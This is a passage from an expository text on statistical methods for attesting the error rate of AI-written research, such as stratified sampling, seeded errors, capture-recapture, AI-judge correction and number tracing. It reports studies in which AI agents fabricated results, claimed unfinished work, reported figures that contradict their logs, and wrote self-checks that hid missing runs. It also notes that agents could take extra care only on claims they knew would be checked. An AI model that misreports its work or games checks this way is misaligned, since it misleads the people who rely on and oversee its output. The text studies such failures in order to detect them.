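A signer who doubts her 60 checks can still use sampling. Statisticians, manufacturers and lawyers have found ways to fix particular weaknesses in a sample, and she can apply most of them to her hundred papers. Each fixes only one or two of the premises her signature relies on.

### Sampling each kind of claim separately

Suppose the developers replaced the model after the fiftieth paper, and each paper has 16 numerical claims and four that interpret the results. The 2,000 claims then fall into four groups, or strata, with 800 numerical and 200 interpretive claims from each model. A simple random sample of 60 would include only about six interpretive claims from the new model. Even if all six were right, up to 39 per cent of the new model's interpretive claims could be wrong.

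In stratified sampling, she decides how many checks each stratum gets and draws a separate random sample from each. The table shows what she could conclude if every check found no errors.

| Checks in each numerical stratum | Checks in each interpretive stratum | Total checks | Upper limit for the whole list | Upper limit for one interpretive stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
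| 15 | 15 | 60 | 7.6% | 18% |
| 59 | 59 | 236 | 2.0% | 5.0% |

If she divides her 60 checks equally among the strata, she learns more about the interpretive claims, but the upper limit on the error rate for the whole list rises above 5 per cent because she checks fewer of the numerical claims that make up most of the list. To attest that the error rate is below 5 per cent in every stratum, she needs about four times as many checks.

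Stratifying a sample saves work when error rates differ widely between groups. In the FabScore study, Chen and colleagues found fabrication rates from 0.4 to 53.6 per cent across five sources. For a batch with equal numbers of claims from each source, a stratified sample would need about a quarter fewer checks than a simple random one to estimate the overall rate with the same precision.

With a stratified sample, the signer relies less on the error rate staying stable. If the next batch has more interpretive claims, she can reweight her estimates to match. She still can't estimate the error rate of a model she has never sampled, and stratifying doesn't make her more likely to recognise an error.

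She should also draw the sample only after the work is finished. She first finalizes the list of claims and saves the code and data, then chooses which ones to check using random numbers that nobody could have known in advance. If a laboratory or an AI agent knew which claims she would check, it could take more care over those, and they would no longer represent the rest.

The list also has to be complete. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audits the references in 50 AI survey papers, after an earlier version of the audit extracted no citations from 16 of them. The new audit found 13 apparently fabricated references, nine of them in three of those 16 papers. A signer whose software can't read some files should put those files in a separate stratum and check some by hand.

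### Planting errors to measure the detection rate

The signer can find out how many errors her checkers miss by planting some. She alters 40 claims in a working copy, mixes them with unaltered ones, and keeps a private record of the changes. This lets her test the checkers against known errors. Renshaw and colleagues point out that laboratories lack known errors to test against when they rescreen negative smears. After the test, the signer discards the altered copy so that no planted error reaches a reader.

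If the checkers find 30 of the 40 seeded errors, their detection rate is about 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 86. At 75 per cent, 60 clean checks of real claims support an error rate below 6.5 per cent. If she cautiously assumes a detection rate of 60 per cent, she needs 99 clean checks to support an error rate below 5 per cent. Her overall confidence would then be about 92 per cent, because the true detection rate could be below 60 per cent.

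This works only if the seeds resemble the real errors. The AI reviewers in the FabScore study raised concerns about 51.9 per cent of fabricated data, 32.5 per cent of false results and 10.2 per cent of experiments that the code did not carry out as described. Only 27 of the 1,027 fabrications involved data, while 883 involved experiments. A laboratory that seeded only fabricated data would have measured a detection rate of about 52 per cent, but the reviewers caught only 13.8 per cent of the actual mixture. After 60 clean checks, the laboratory would have concluded that the error rate was below 9 per cent, when the checks supported only a rate below 35 per cent.

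Seeded errors are often too easy to find. The first set planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* was so basic that the test was useless for comparing models, and making it harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors that undermined the key claims of 623 papers, which makes them more like the errors a signer most needs to catch. But each error had to be detectable from the text alone, so the test doesn't show how well a checker finds faults that appear only in code or logs.

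A checker's detection rate can also vary a lot by type of error. In the astrophysics papers used for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the best checker found 80 per cent of the planted numerical errors but only 47 per cent of the misrepresented citations. It found 71 per cent of errors overall, in a test with roughly equal numbers of four error types. If 70 per cent of a research system's real errors were misrepresented citations and the other three types made up 10 per cent each, the same checker would catch about 56 per cent.

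The proportion of seeds also matters, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If the signer mixed 40 seeds with 60 real claims, her checkers would soon notice that many claims were false and look harder than usual. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* limits this problem by spreading 12 errors over three copies of each paper. The signer could spread her 40 seeds among several hundred real claims, which would also give her a larger sample of real claims.

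Errors already found in the same system's papers are a good source of seeds. Tang and colleagues gave their reviewers a list of eight integrity failures to look for, including papers that describe one model while the code runs another. The signer can recreate that mismatch by editing a paper's description of its model. But such a list includes only errors that someone noticed, so seeds copied from it will probably be easier to find than the errors that remain.

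Seeding measures how often she recognises the kinds of error she plants, so she doesn't have to assume that she would. It doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

### Estimating missed errors from two checkers

She can also estimate the number of missed errors by comparing two people's work. Suppose two checkers separately examine the same 300 claims. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second checker found six of the first checker's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. If his 10 are half of the total, there are 20:

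*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors found by each checker, and *m* is the number found by both. Together they found 16 different errors, so about four of the estimated 20 remain. The first checker's count alone would have given an error rate of 4 per cent, but the estimate gives 6.7 per cent, which is above the signer's tolerable rate.

This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to a study of fish in 1896 and note that it suits any search by two or more people for a finite number of items. With counts this small, the estimate is rough. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 16 to 25 errors, so between zero and nine could remain.

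The formula assumes that the checkers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If the 300 claims also contain 10 omissions that neither checker could notice, the checkers' lists and the estimate of 20 stay the same, but the true total is 30, and 14 errors remain instead of 4.

The estimate can be far too low even if every error has some chance of being found. Suppose there are 40 errors, and two checkers each find 90 per cent of the easier half and 10 per cent of the harder half. Each finds 20 on average, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which is almost the same as the number they have found together, but another 16 remain. AI models often make the same mistakes, so two AI checkers could easily produce a result like this.

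Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used inspections by professionals at a NASA centre of documents that each contained 15 to 29 defects. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method met their standard of a typical error within 20 per cent and no wild estimates. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

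More checkers can also show whether the first two were independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews attempts to count disease cases this way and strongly recommends using at least three sources for this reason.

False alarms push the estimate up instead. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. A checker's false alarm has the same effect if the other checker doesn't repeat it, so the signer should confirm every reported error before calculating the estimate.

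Sometimes she can't match the two lists, perhaps because two AI tools report only an error count for each paper. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that one checker's counts can't separate the error rate from the detection rate, since 12 reported errors could be all of 12 or half of 24. With two independent checkers, she can estimate both rates from how closely their counts vary together across papers. But the method assumes that errors are scattered at random. In AI-written papers they tend to cluster, so both counts would rise in the worst papers. This would make both checkers look better than they are, and the estimated error rate would again be too low.

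Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for deciding not to sign than for deciding to sign. If the estimate is well above her tolerable rate once she has removed the false alarms, she has good reason to refuse. An estimate below that rate is weak reassurance unless she has many checkers that work in quite different ways.

### Correcting an AI judge with expert checks

An AI judge could examine all 2,000 claims, but its count of errors might be badly wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such a count anyway. The AI judges every item, experts judge a random sample, and the average difference between their verdicts on that sample is used to correct the AI's total.

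Let *f* be 1 if the AI judge calls a claim false and 0 if it calls it right, and let *Y* be the experts' verdict on the same scale. The estimated error rate is

(average of *f* over the whole batch) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 120 of the 2,000 claims, or 6 per cent. Experts then check 200 claims drawn at random, which takes about 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

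| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts found it false | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Experts found it right | 1 | 187 | 188 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

In the sample, the judge flagged 5 per cent of the claims and the experts found 6 per cent false, so the average difference is −1 percentage point. The estimate is

6% − (5% − 6%) = 7%

or about 140 false claims. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance of *f* − *Y* divided by the sample size, which here is about 2 percentage points. The error rate is therefore probably between 5 and 9 per cent, and she should not sign for "below 5 per cent". From the experts' verdicts alone she would have had 6 per cent with a margin of 3.3 points, which leaves the question open. The experts would have needed about 570 checks to reach the same precision without the judge.

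The estimate is valid even if the AI judge is biased. If the judge flagged every claim, its total would be 100 per cent and the average difference in the sample would be 94 points. Subtracting one from the other gives 6 per cent, the same as the experts' own figure. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. The margin of error depends mainly on how often the judge and the experts disagree, so the judge helps only if it disagrees with them on fewer claims than are false. This is hard to achieve when errors are rare. If 1 claim in 1,000 is false, the judge has to be wrong less often than that. *PPI++* (2023) deals with poor judges by choosing a weight for their verdicts from the data, which falls towards zero if the verdicts are useless.

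The formula for the margin also fails when there are too few disagreements. If the experts agreed with the judge on all 200 claims, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though, by the rule of three, the judge could still be wrong about 1.5 per cent of claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer other versions for small samples, but none of them can detect an error too rare to appear in the sample.

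A judge may be reliable on copied numbers and poor on interpretation. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) therefore correct and weight the judge separately in each stratum, then combine the results according to the strata's sizes. They also work out how to divide the experts' checks among the strata. The gain is largest when the judge's accuracy varies most between strata.

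The method corrects the judge to match the experts' verdicts, so it relies on the experts being right. If the experts recognise only 75 per cent of false claims and raise no false alarms, an estimate of 7 per cent implies a true rate of about 9.3 per cent. The signer could measure the experts' detection rate with seeded errors and adjust the estimate accordingly.

She also has to keep the experts' sample separate from the judge's training. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for both makes the judge's errors look smaller than they are and makes the interval too narrow. Rewriting the prompt until the judge agreed with the experts on these 200 claims would cause the same problem.

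Showing experts only the claims the judge seems unsure about saves their time, but it biases the result unless every claim has a known chance of selection and the verdicts are weighted to account for it. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tests one way of choosing such claims, but acknowledges that it has no defence against a judge that deceptively appears familiar with a claim.

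Prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate from the same number of expert checks, and the signer doesn't need to know in advance how the judge goes wrong. It does not certify single claims. In the example, about 30 of the 1,880 claims that the judge passed are probably false. Nobody knows which ones, so the engineer who wants to rely on claim 1,412 still needs someone to check it.

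### When to check more

A signer who receives a new batch every month needs a rule for how much to check each time. Factories have used such rules for decades. *Military Standard 105* (2022) describes a US standard with three levels of inspection (normal, tightened and reduced) and rules for switching between them. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* sets out the main switching rules.

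| Current level | New level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | 2 of 5 consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Normal | Reduced | 10 consecutive batches pass, along with other conditions |
| Reduced | Normal | 1 batch fails |
| Tightened | Inspection stops | 5 consecutive batches stay on tightened inspection |

Suppose the signer checks 60 claims a month and fails any batch in which she finds an error. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least two of five batches fail is about 3 per cent. If the rate rises to 1 in 50, the chance is about 97 per cent. The two-in-five rule therefore detects a change she could easily dismiss as bad luck in a single month.

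In a factory, tightened inspection usually means allowing fewer defects in a sample of the same size. The signer already allows none, so she would have to tighten inspection by drawing a larger sample, perhaps 300 claims instead of 60. If she moved to reduced inspection and found no defects in 30 claims, she could say only that the defect rate for that batch was below 9.5 per cent. Any stronger statement would depend on results from past batches, and her attestation should mention this.

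*MIL-STD-1916*, a later standard, sensibly requires the manufacturer to correct the cause of the defects, as well as produce five good batches, before inspection returns to normal. If the problems persist, the government can stop accepting the product until the causes are eliminated, and inspection must then restart at the tightened level. For AI-generated research, the developer would need to find the faulty script or prompt, since the next few batches might pass only because they didn't use it.

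The signer often knows about a change before any batch fails, so she doesn't have to wait for two failures. She could move to tightened inspection whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt or the tools, or when the system starts work in a new field. Other good triggers would be an unfamiliar kind of error, a drop in the share of seeded errors that her checkers catch, or more frequent disagreement between the AI judge and the experts. The old model's record of clean batches wouldn't carry over to a new model.

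These rules let her notice when the error rate changes instead of assuming it is stable. They work slowly, though, so she may sign for several bad batches before the second failure. They also respond only to errors she finds, so a rise in very rare errors, or in errors she can't recognise, would not trigger them.

### How lawyers sample the documents they discard

Lawyers already sign off on work done mostly by software. In an American lawsuit, each side has to search its own files for documents relevant to the case and hand them over. There may be millions of files, so lawyers often use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from their decisions on some documents and predicts which others are relevant. People read the documents that are likely to be relevant, but nobody reads most of the rest.

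To check what the search missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. They call this an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share in the whole discard pile. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains that the test is popular partly because relevant documents can be so rare that a random sample of the whole collection would contain too few to be useful.

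Courts have ordered elusion tests even for simple keyword searches. In a January 2023 patent case, a court ordered the company Deal Genius to repeat part of its search and then sample the documents that its search terms had not matched, according to FindLaw. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes another case, in which the court ordered a test although the defendants had objected that it was too burdensome. Under Rule 26(g), a federal rule, a lawyer's signature certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry, which makes this a close precedent for the signer's attestation.

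The test has well-known weaknesses. A sample of 2,399 documents gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number among lawyers. The margin applies to the share of discarded documents that are relevant, but the other side usually wants to know recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found.

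Suppose a search finds 5,000 relevant documents and discards a million others, and a sample of 2,399 discarded documents contains 12 relevant ones. Although that is only 0.5 per cent of the sample, it implies that the search missed about 5,000 documents and so found only half of the relevant ones. Allowing for chance, its recall could be anywhere from about 36 to 64 per cent. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can estimate recall. It also objects that they expect validation of the software but not of keyword searches or manual review.

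An elusion test can also miss relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected, if it samples only documents that nobody has read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide for users of its review software, recommends sampling all documents.

Repeating the test until it passes is another problem. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes teams that stop reviewing if a sample of the discard pile contains no relevant documents, and otherwise resume the review and test again later. This makes them more likely to stop on an unusually favourable sample. The signer could make the same mistake. A batch in which 5 per cent of claims are false has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing 59 checks, but if she drew up to five fresh samples, stopping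 at the first pass, that chance would rise to 22 per cent. She should decide how many samples to take before drawing the first, and report all of them.

For the signer, the claims that an AI judge has passed are like the discard pile in a legal document search. In the example above, she could have experts check all 120 flagged claims and correct the false ones, then check a random 60 of the other 1,880. If the experts found no errors in those 60, and had missed none, up to about 90 false claims could remain among the 1,880. A court may accept a search that misses some documents, as long as it was reasonable. Readers of the papers are unlikely to be as forgiving about the claims that the conclusions depend on, so she should check all of those before she samples the rest.

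## Checking every result or the process that made it

Around 1960 the Pillsbury Company began developing food for the American space programme. Food poisoning in a spacecraft could have killed the crew, so NASA wanted to be nearly certain that every packet was safe. Pillsbury would normally have tested a sample of the finished food, but its scientists found that enough testing to be that certain would use up most of each batch. Testing a packet for bacteria means opening it, and by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 clean packets to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are contaminated.

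Pillsbury decided to control the steps that made the food instead. Its method became known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), and American regulators now require it for meat, poultry, seafood and juice. A manufacturer lists the hazards, then finds the steps at which it can prevent or remove each one. For each step it sets a measurable limit, checks that the limit is met, plans what to do if it isn't, and keeps records. In pasteurisation, for example, holding milk at 72 degrees Celsius for 15 seconds kills the usual disease-causing bacteria, so a dairy monitors the temperature and diverts any milk that was too cool. Manufacturers still test some finished food, mainly to confirm that the controls work.

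For some steps in research, a signer can check the process instead of every result. An AI system that writes references from memory may invent a few, but it can't if it has to take each one from a database. Google's research system, the Science One Framework, gets every reference from an online index of papers, and Meng and Pfister (2026) report that none were invented. *Beyond fabrication* recommends a similar control for numbers, in which a script inserts them from the results files so that the agent never retypes them. A signer could then examine one script instead of hundreds of numbers.

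The rest of the method is harder to transfer. Food scientists know which organisms cause disease and how much heat kills them, and the same temperature works in every dairy, but nobody knows of a setting that stops an AI system from misinterpreting a result. A manufacturer also needs a fairly complete list of hazards, whereas AI systems make errors that no reviewer has thought of, and their developers keep changing the models. Unlike testing food, checking a claim doesn't destroy it, so the signer can check all 2,000 of hers if she has the time or software can do it for her.

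### What the finished paper leaves out

In the Carnegie Mellon study *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 114 of 135 AI-written papers failed an integrity check. The study shows why a full check needs more than the papers themselves. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, with the original code and data and no time limit. An AI judge then graded every submission four times, using the paper, its code and the logs of what the agent had run.

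The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not completed in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. A paper failed if it broke a single integrity condition, but 104 papers would still have failed if the judge had allowed each to break a tenth of the conditions. No submission met all the scientists' requirements.

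Lee and colleagues did not test how many failures graders would miss if they read only the manuscripts. The most common faults, however, are contradictions between the paper and something outside it. *Beyond fabrication*, which analyses the same judgments, describes a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. Each paper could be internally consistent, so a referee could read it closely without finding the fault. This fits the earlier test by Luo and colleagues, in which auditors did little better than guessing until they saw records of the work.

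The agents' own checks were often too lenient. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs, and in 58 the agent had accepted limited checks as proof of success or ignored evidence against it. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but left four of the runs out of its schedule. It then used the same faulty schedule to write a program that checked whether every run was complete, and the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A check against the original plan would have found the missing runs.

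An outside AI judge has weaknesses too. *Beyond fabrication* had a second judge grade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six, and the two agreed on only 22. On average, only about 2.4 of the official judge's conditions per paper concerned tracing numbers, so it looked at a few headline figures. Although the official judge had access to everything, its check of the numbers was closer to a judgement sample than a full check.

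### Tracing every number

In *Beyond fabrication*, a check that only searched an agent's files for each number in its paper would have accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. Of the 53 numbers that human checkers could not trace to a proper source, 47 appeared in the files but referred to something else. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the older method it was being compared with. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

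The researchers' stricter checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It also substitutes slightly different numbers into the same sentence, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92 per cent) were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers in the papers, and most of the rest were traceable too. The checker's failure to certify a number is therefore poor evidence that the number is wrong.

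If 1,600 of the signer's 2,000 claims are numerical, the checker would certify about 370 of them at these rates. About 30 of those would lack a proper source, and more than 1,200 other numerical claims would be left for someone else to examine. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the checker accepted seven. On claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, the two were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both accepted. Using both would settle some claims quite reliably, but a person would still have many left to check.

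*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines number tracing with code inspection. Its software looks for numbers that are missing from the logs, sign changes, made-up data and results typed directly into a script. An AI auditor then reads the code, logs and report. Neither stage reruns the experiments. The researchers tested the method on 16 project folders, seven of which contained defects. They had planted five of the defects, and the other two had arisen naturally.

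| Check | Defective folders blocked | Clean folders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet only | 6 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Codex only | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Software and Codex | 7 of 7 | 2 of 9 |

The software missed a script that divided by the wrong sample size and a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. In both cases the numbers matched the logs. One of its five successes was partly luck, because it blocked a report with a wrong total for an unrelated reason. Claude Sonnet found all five planted defects but missed the wrong sample size every time, which is another sign that planted errors can be too easy to find.

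These results probably overstate how well the method works. Yang and colleagues could see the 16 folders while they finished the software, and they later changed one folder's label from defective to clean. They also ran the finished software, unchanged, on 18 new reports, where it wrongly flagged only two of 289 numbers. But none of those reports contained the fault that its task was designed to provoke, so the test could not measure how many defects the software finds in new work.

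### Re-running the code

Tracing a number to a log shows that the agent recorded it, and rerunning the code shows whether the code can produce it. In Google's audit, described in *ScientistOne* (2026), a language model extracts the main score from each paper, and software compares it with the score from a fresh run of the submitted program on the official test. The audit also looks up every reference, compares the described method with the code, and checks for programs that earn a high score without solving the problem.

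Google applied the audit to 75 papers by five systems, all on problems in the design of computer systems. Meng and Pfister report that the Science One Framework reproduced every score and came first on all four checks. The worst rival system invented 21 per cent of its references, and some rivals' papers described elaborate methods when the code used a simple rule. These are serious faults regardless of who found them. But an outside group's audit would be stronger evidence of the Science One Framework's lead, because Google designed both the framework and the audit around the idea that every claim should have a recorded source.

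The audit was also unusually easy to run because each problem came with an official program that scored the answer. Most research has no such program, and repeating an experiment can take as many resources as the original. Re-running alone would also not expose the made-up success rate in the FabScore study, because the script would give nearly the same figure each time. A signer who re-runs all the code can attest that it produces the reported numbers, but she needs other evidence that the experiment was a fair test.

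### What remains after a computer accepts a proof

Mathematics allows a more complete check, because Lean can examine every step of a formal proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step, but it reports each use. The public files for the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 list no placeholders in the main proofs, so the formal theorems hold.

A reader still needs to know whether the theorems checked by the proof assistant Lean are the ones in the manuscript. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes how they can differ, drawing on work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen. In a published Lean version of a proof about the equations of fluid flow, one estimate involved *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4. Lean can also accept a statement in which "odd" has been replaced with "prime". An AI system that keeps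 rewriting its translation until Lean accepts it may end up proving an easier theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful, so someone who understands the intended theorem has to compare it with the translation.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the formal statement from the published theorem, and both from the achievement claimed in the announcement. They examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters, and none reports a confirmed error in a main result that still stands. The assessments vary in depth, and three chapters have only one each. They also organised the project and wrote some of the reviews, so their audit is not independent of the record it evaluates.

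The fourth chapter shows how an advertised claim can differ from a theorem. Connes's rigidity conjecture is that two groups of a certain kind must be the same if particular algebras built from them are the same. One pair of different groups with the same algebra is enough to refute it, and OpenAI's formal theorem gives an infinite family of such groups. Another mathematician, working separately with AI help, found a single pair, which confirms that the conjecture is false but does not confirm the stronger theorem. Lean can't check who deserves credit for a method. For the fifth chapter, the reviewers accepted the mathematics but wanted a clearer distinction between the new results and the established methods behind them.

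Human reviewers can also misread a manuscript. In an early audit of the sixth chapter, on a problem in quantum information, the auditors objected that a condition used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The manuscript's condition was correct, but it marked failure with a bar over a symbol, and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. A signer should check any reported error against the original document before she corrects the paper or counts the error in her estimate.

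One reviewer found the eighth chapter's written argument too compressed to verify in full and asked for major revisions. Another asked only for minor ones, and neither found an error. Because the formal proof passed Lean, the first reviewer's difficulty is a reason to improve the explanation, not to doubt the formal theorem. But a signer who attests that people have checked the written proof would be claiming more than the reviews support.

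OpenAI's larger release in October 2026 was checked much less completely. About 42 per cent of its main results came with Lean proofs, and Eigner and colleagues quote the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". If each of the 372 problems had one main result, about 156 results had a formal proof and 216 did not. A signer for the whole release would have to check these two groups separately. For the results with formal proofs, she could compare each formal statement and its definitions with the published theorem, without reading the proof. For the rest, she would need people or AI systems to check the arguments themselves, and a clean sample from the formally proved group would be no evidence that these arguments were correct.

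### When a few random checks are enough

An ordinary proof can contain one false step among thousands of correct ones, and a spot check will probably miss it. This is a consequence of how people write proofs. In 1992 a group of computer scientists including Sanjeev Arora and Madhu Sudan completed the proof of the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem. They showed that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The number of bits doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

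If the original proof is valid, the checker always accepts the rewritten one. If the claim is false, the checker rejects anything offered as a proof at least half the time, however cleverly someone has constructed it. Twenty separate tests would all miss a false claim with a probability of at most

(1/2)^20

or about one in a million.

The rewriting spreads any error across the whole text. Suppose part of a proof is a list of 100 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 99 or less passes through them. The author replaces the list with a table of the polynomial's values at 10,007 points, using remainders after division by the prime number 10,007 to keep the values small. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 99 points, so changing one of the original numbers changes at least 9,908 of the 10,007 values. A random check would land on a changed value 99 per cent of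 the time in the new table, compared with 1 per cent in the original list.

The checker has no correct table to compare against, so the full method needs further tests. Some check that nearly all the values come from a single polynomial, and others check that the encoded steps follow the rules of proof. Each test also needs only a few random positions. The checker must choose the positions after the author has fixed the text, for the same reason that the signer draws her sample after the work is finished.

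Mathematicians rarely need to spot-check a Lean proof, because a computer can check all of it. Related methods are more useful in cryptography, where they let one computer prove to another that it carried out a long calculation correctly. A laboratory could in principle use them to show that a given program and dataset produce the number in its paper, without readers having to rerun the program. Producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the original calculation.

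The theorem depends on exact rules for what makes a step valid. No such rules settle whether an experiment supports a theory, or whether a sample of patients was suitable. Logic also can't determine what a thermometer showed, so a computer can encode an invented temperature reading and every calculation based on it without producing any contradiction. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the formal claim matches the words in a paper. The signer can't get this kind of assurance from her 60 checks because her hundred papers are in ordinary prose, where one false claim can leave every other sentence unchanged.

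### Recording who decided what

Some errors begin with a decision that leaves little trace in the final paper. An agent might drop a difficult test, change the question slightly or choose the easier reading of an ambiguous sentence. Eigner and colleagues propose a way to record such decisions. A person first states the claims and what would count as success. The list is then fixed, and several tools check each claim separately. Every tool works from the original wording so that one tool's misreading doesn't spread to the others.

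After each check, the AI describes in plain language what the tool tested, and an auditor compares that description with the original claim. The auditor can also change one assumption at a time and repeat the check. If the result stays the same when it should have changed, the check didn't use that assumption. A person decides how to handle ambiguous wording and any mismatch, then accepts or rejects the final verdicts. A report records which decisions came from the person and which from the AI.

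The researchers tried only part of this, on two short claims. One was that the largest value of *x*e^−*x* for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The system separated these two readings before running any tools. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, disproved the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB could not settle either. The trial did not include the audit or the report on who decided what. It shows how the method handles an ambiguity, but it did not measure how many errors the method would catch in a real paper.

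In a larger study comparing systems that keep different amounts of evidence, *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built XCIENTIST, which links its claims to the sources, code and experiments behind them. In one project, the system was supposed to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the first version it produced replaced the model altogether. The records showed what had run, and later versions restored the original model. Without the records, a reader could have credited the result to a design that nobody had tested.

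Wang and colleagues examined 362 links between XCIENTIST's claims and their evidence, and 344 links from three other systems. They could not verify 7.2 per cent of XCIENTIST's links, against 41.8 to 58.6 per cent for the others. At first, they confirmed mismatches in three of XCIENTIST's links and one of EvoScientist's 111, about 1 per cent each, and in between 5 and 6 per cent of the links from each of the other two systems. An AI model then searched more widely for evidence on the unverified links. XCIENTIST's total rose only to four, still about 1 per cent, but the rates for the other three rose to between 8 and 19 per cent, because most of their mismatches had been missed at first owing to poor records.

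These figures come from the team that built XCIENTIST. Each system also made its own claims, some of which may have been easier to support. The labels were uncertain too. When people reviewed 20 selected links, they kept the automated label for 14 and changed the other six to "supported", mostly because they found more evidence. The comparison is better evidence that good records make errors easier to find than that they make a system more accurate.

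A record of the process can also repeat the mistake it should reveal. In Eigner and colleagues' system, the same AI writes the formal versions of a claim and the plain-language descriptions of what the tools checked. If it misinterprets the claim, both may contain the same error and so agree with each other. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample of claims with a different model or a human reviewer. Similarly, a dairy has reason to test some of its milk even when the temperature records look perfect, because the thermometer could be wrong.
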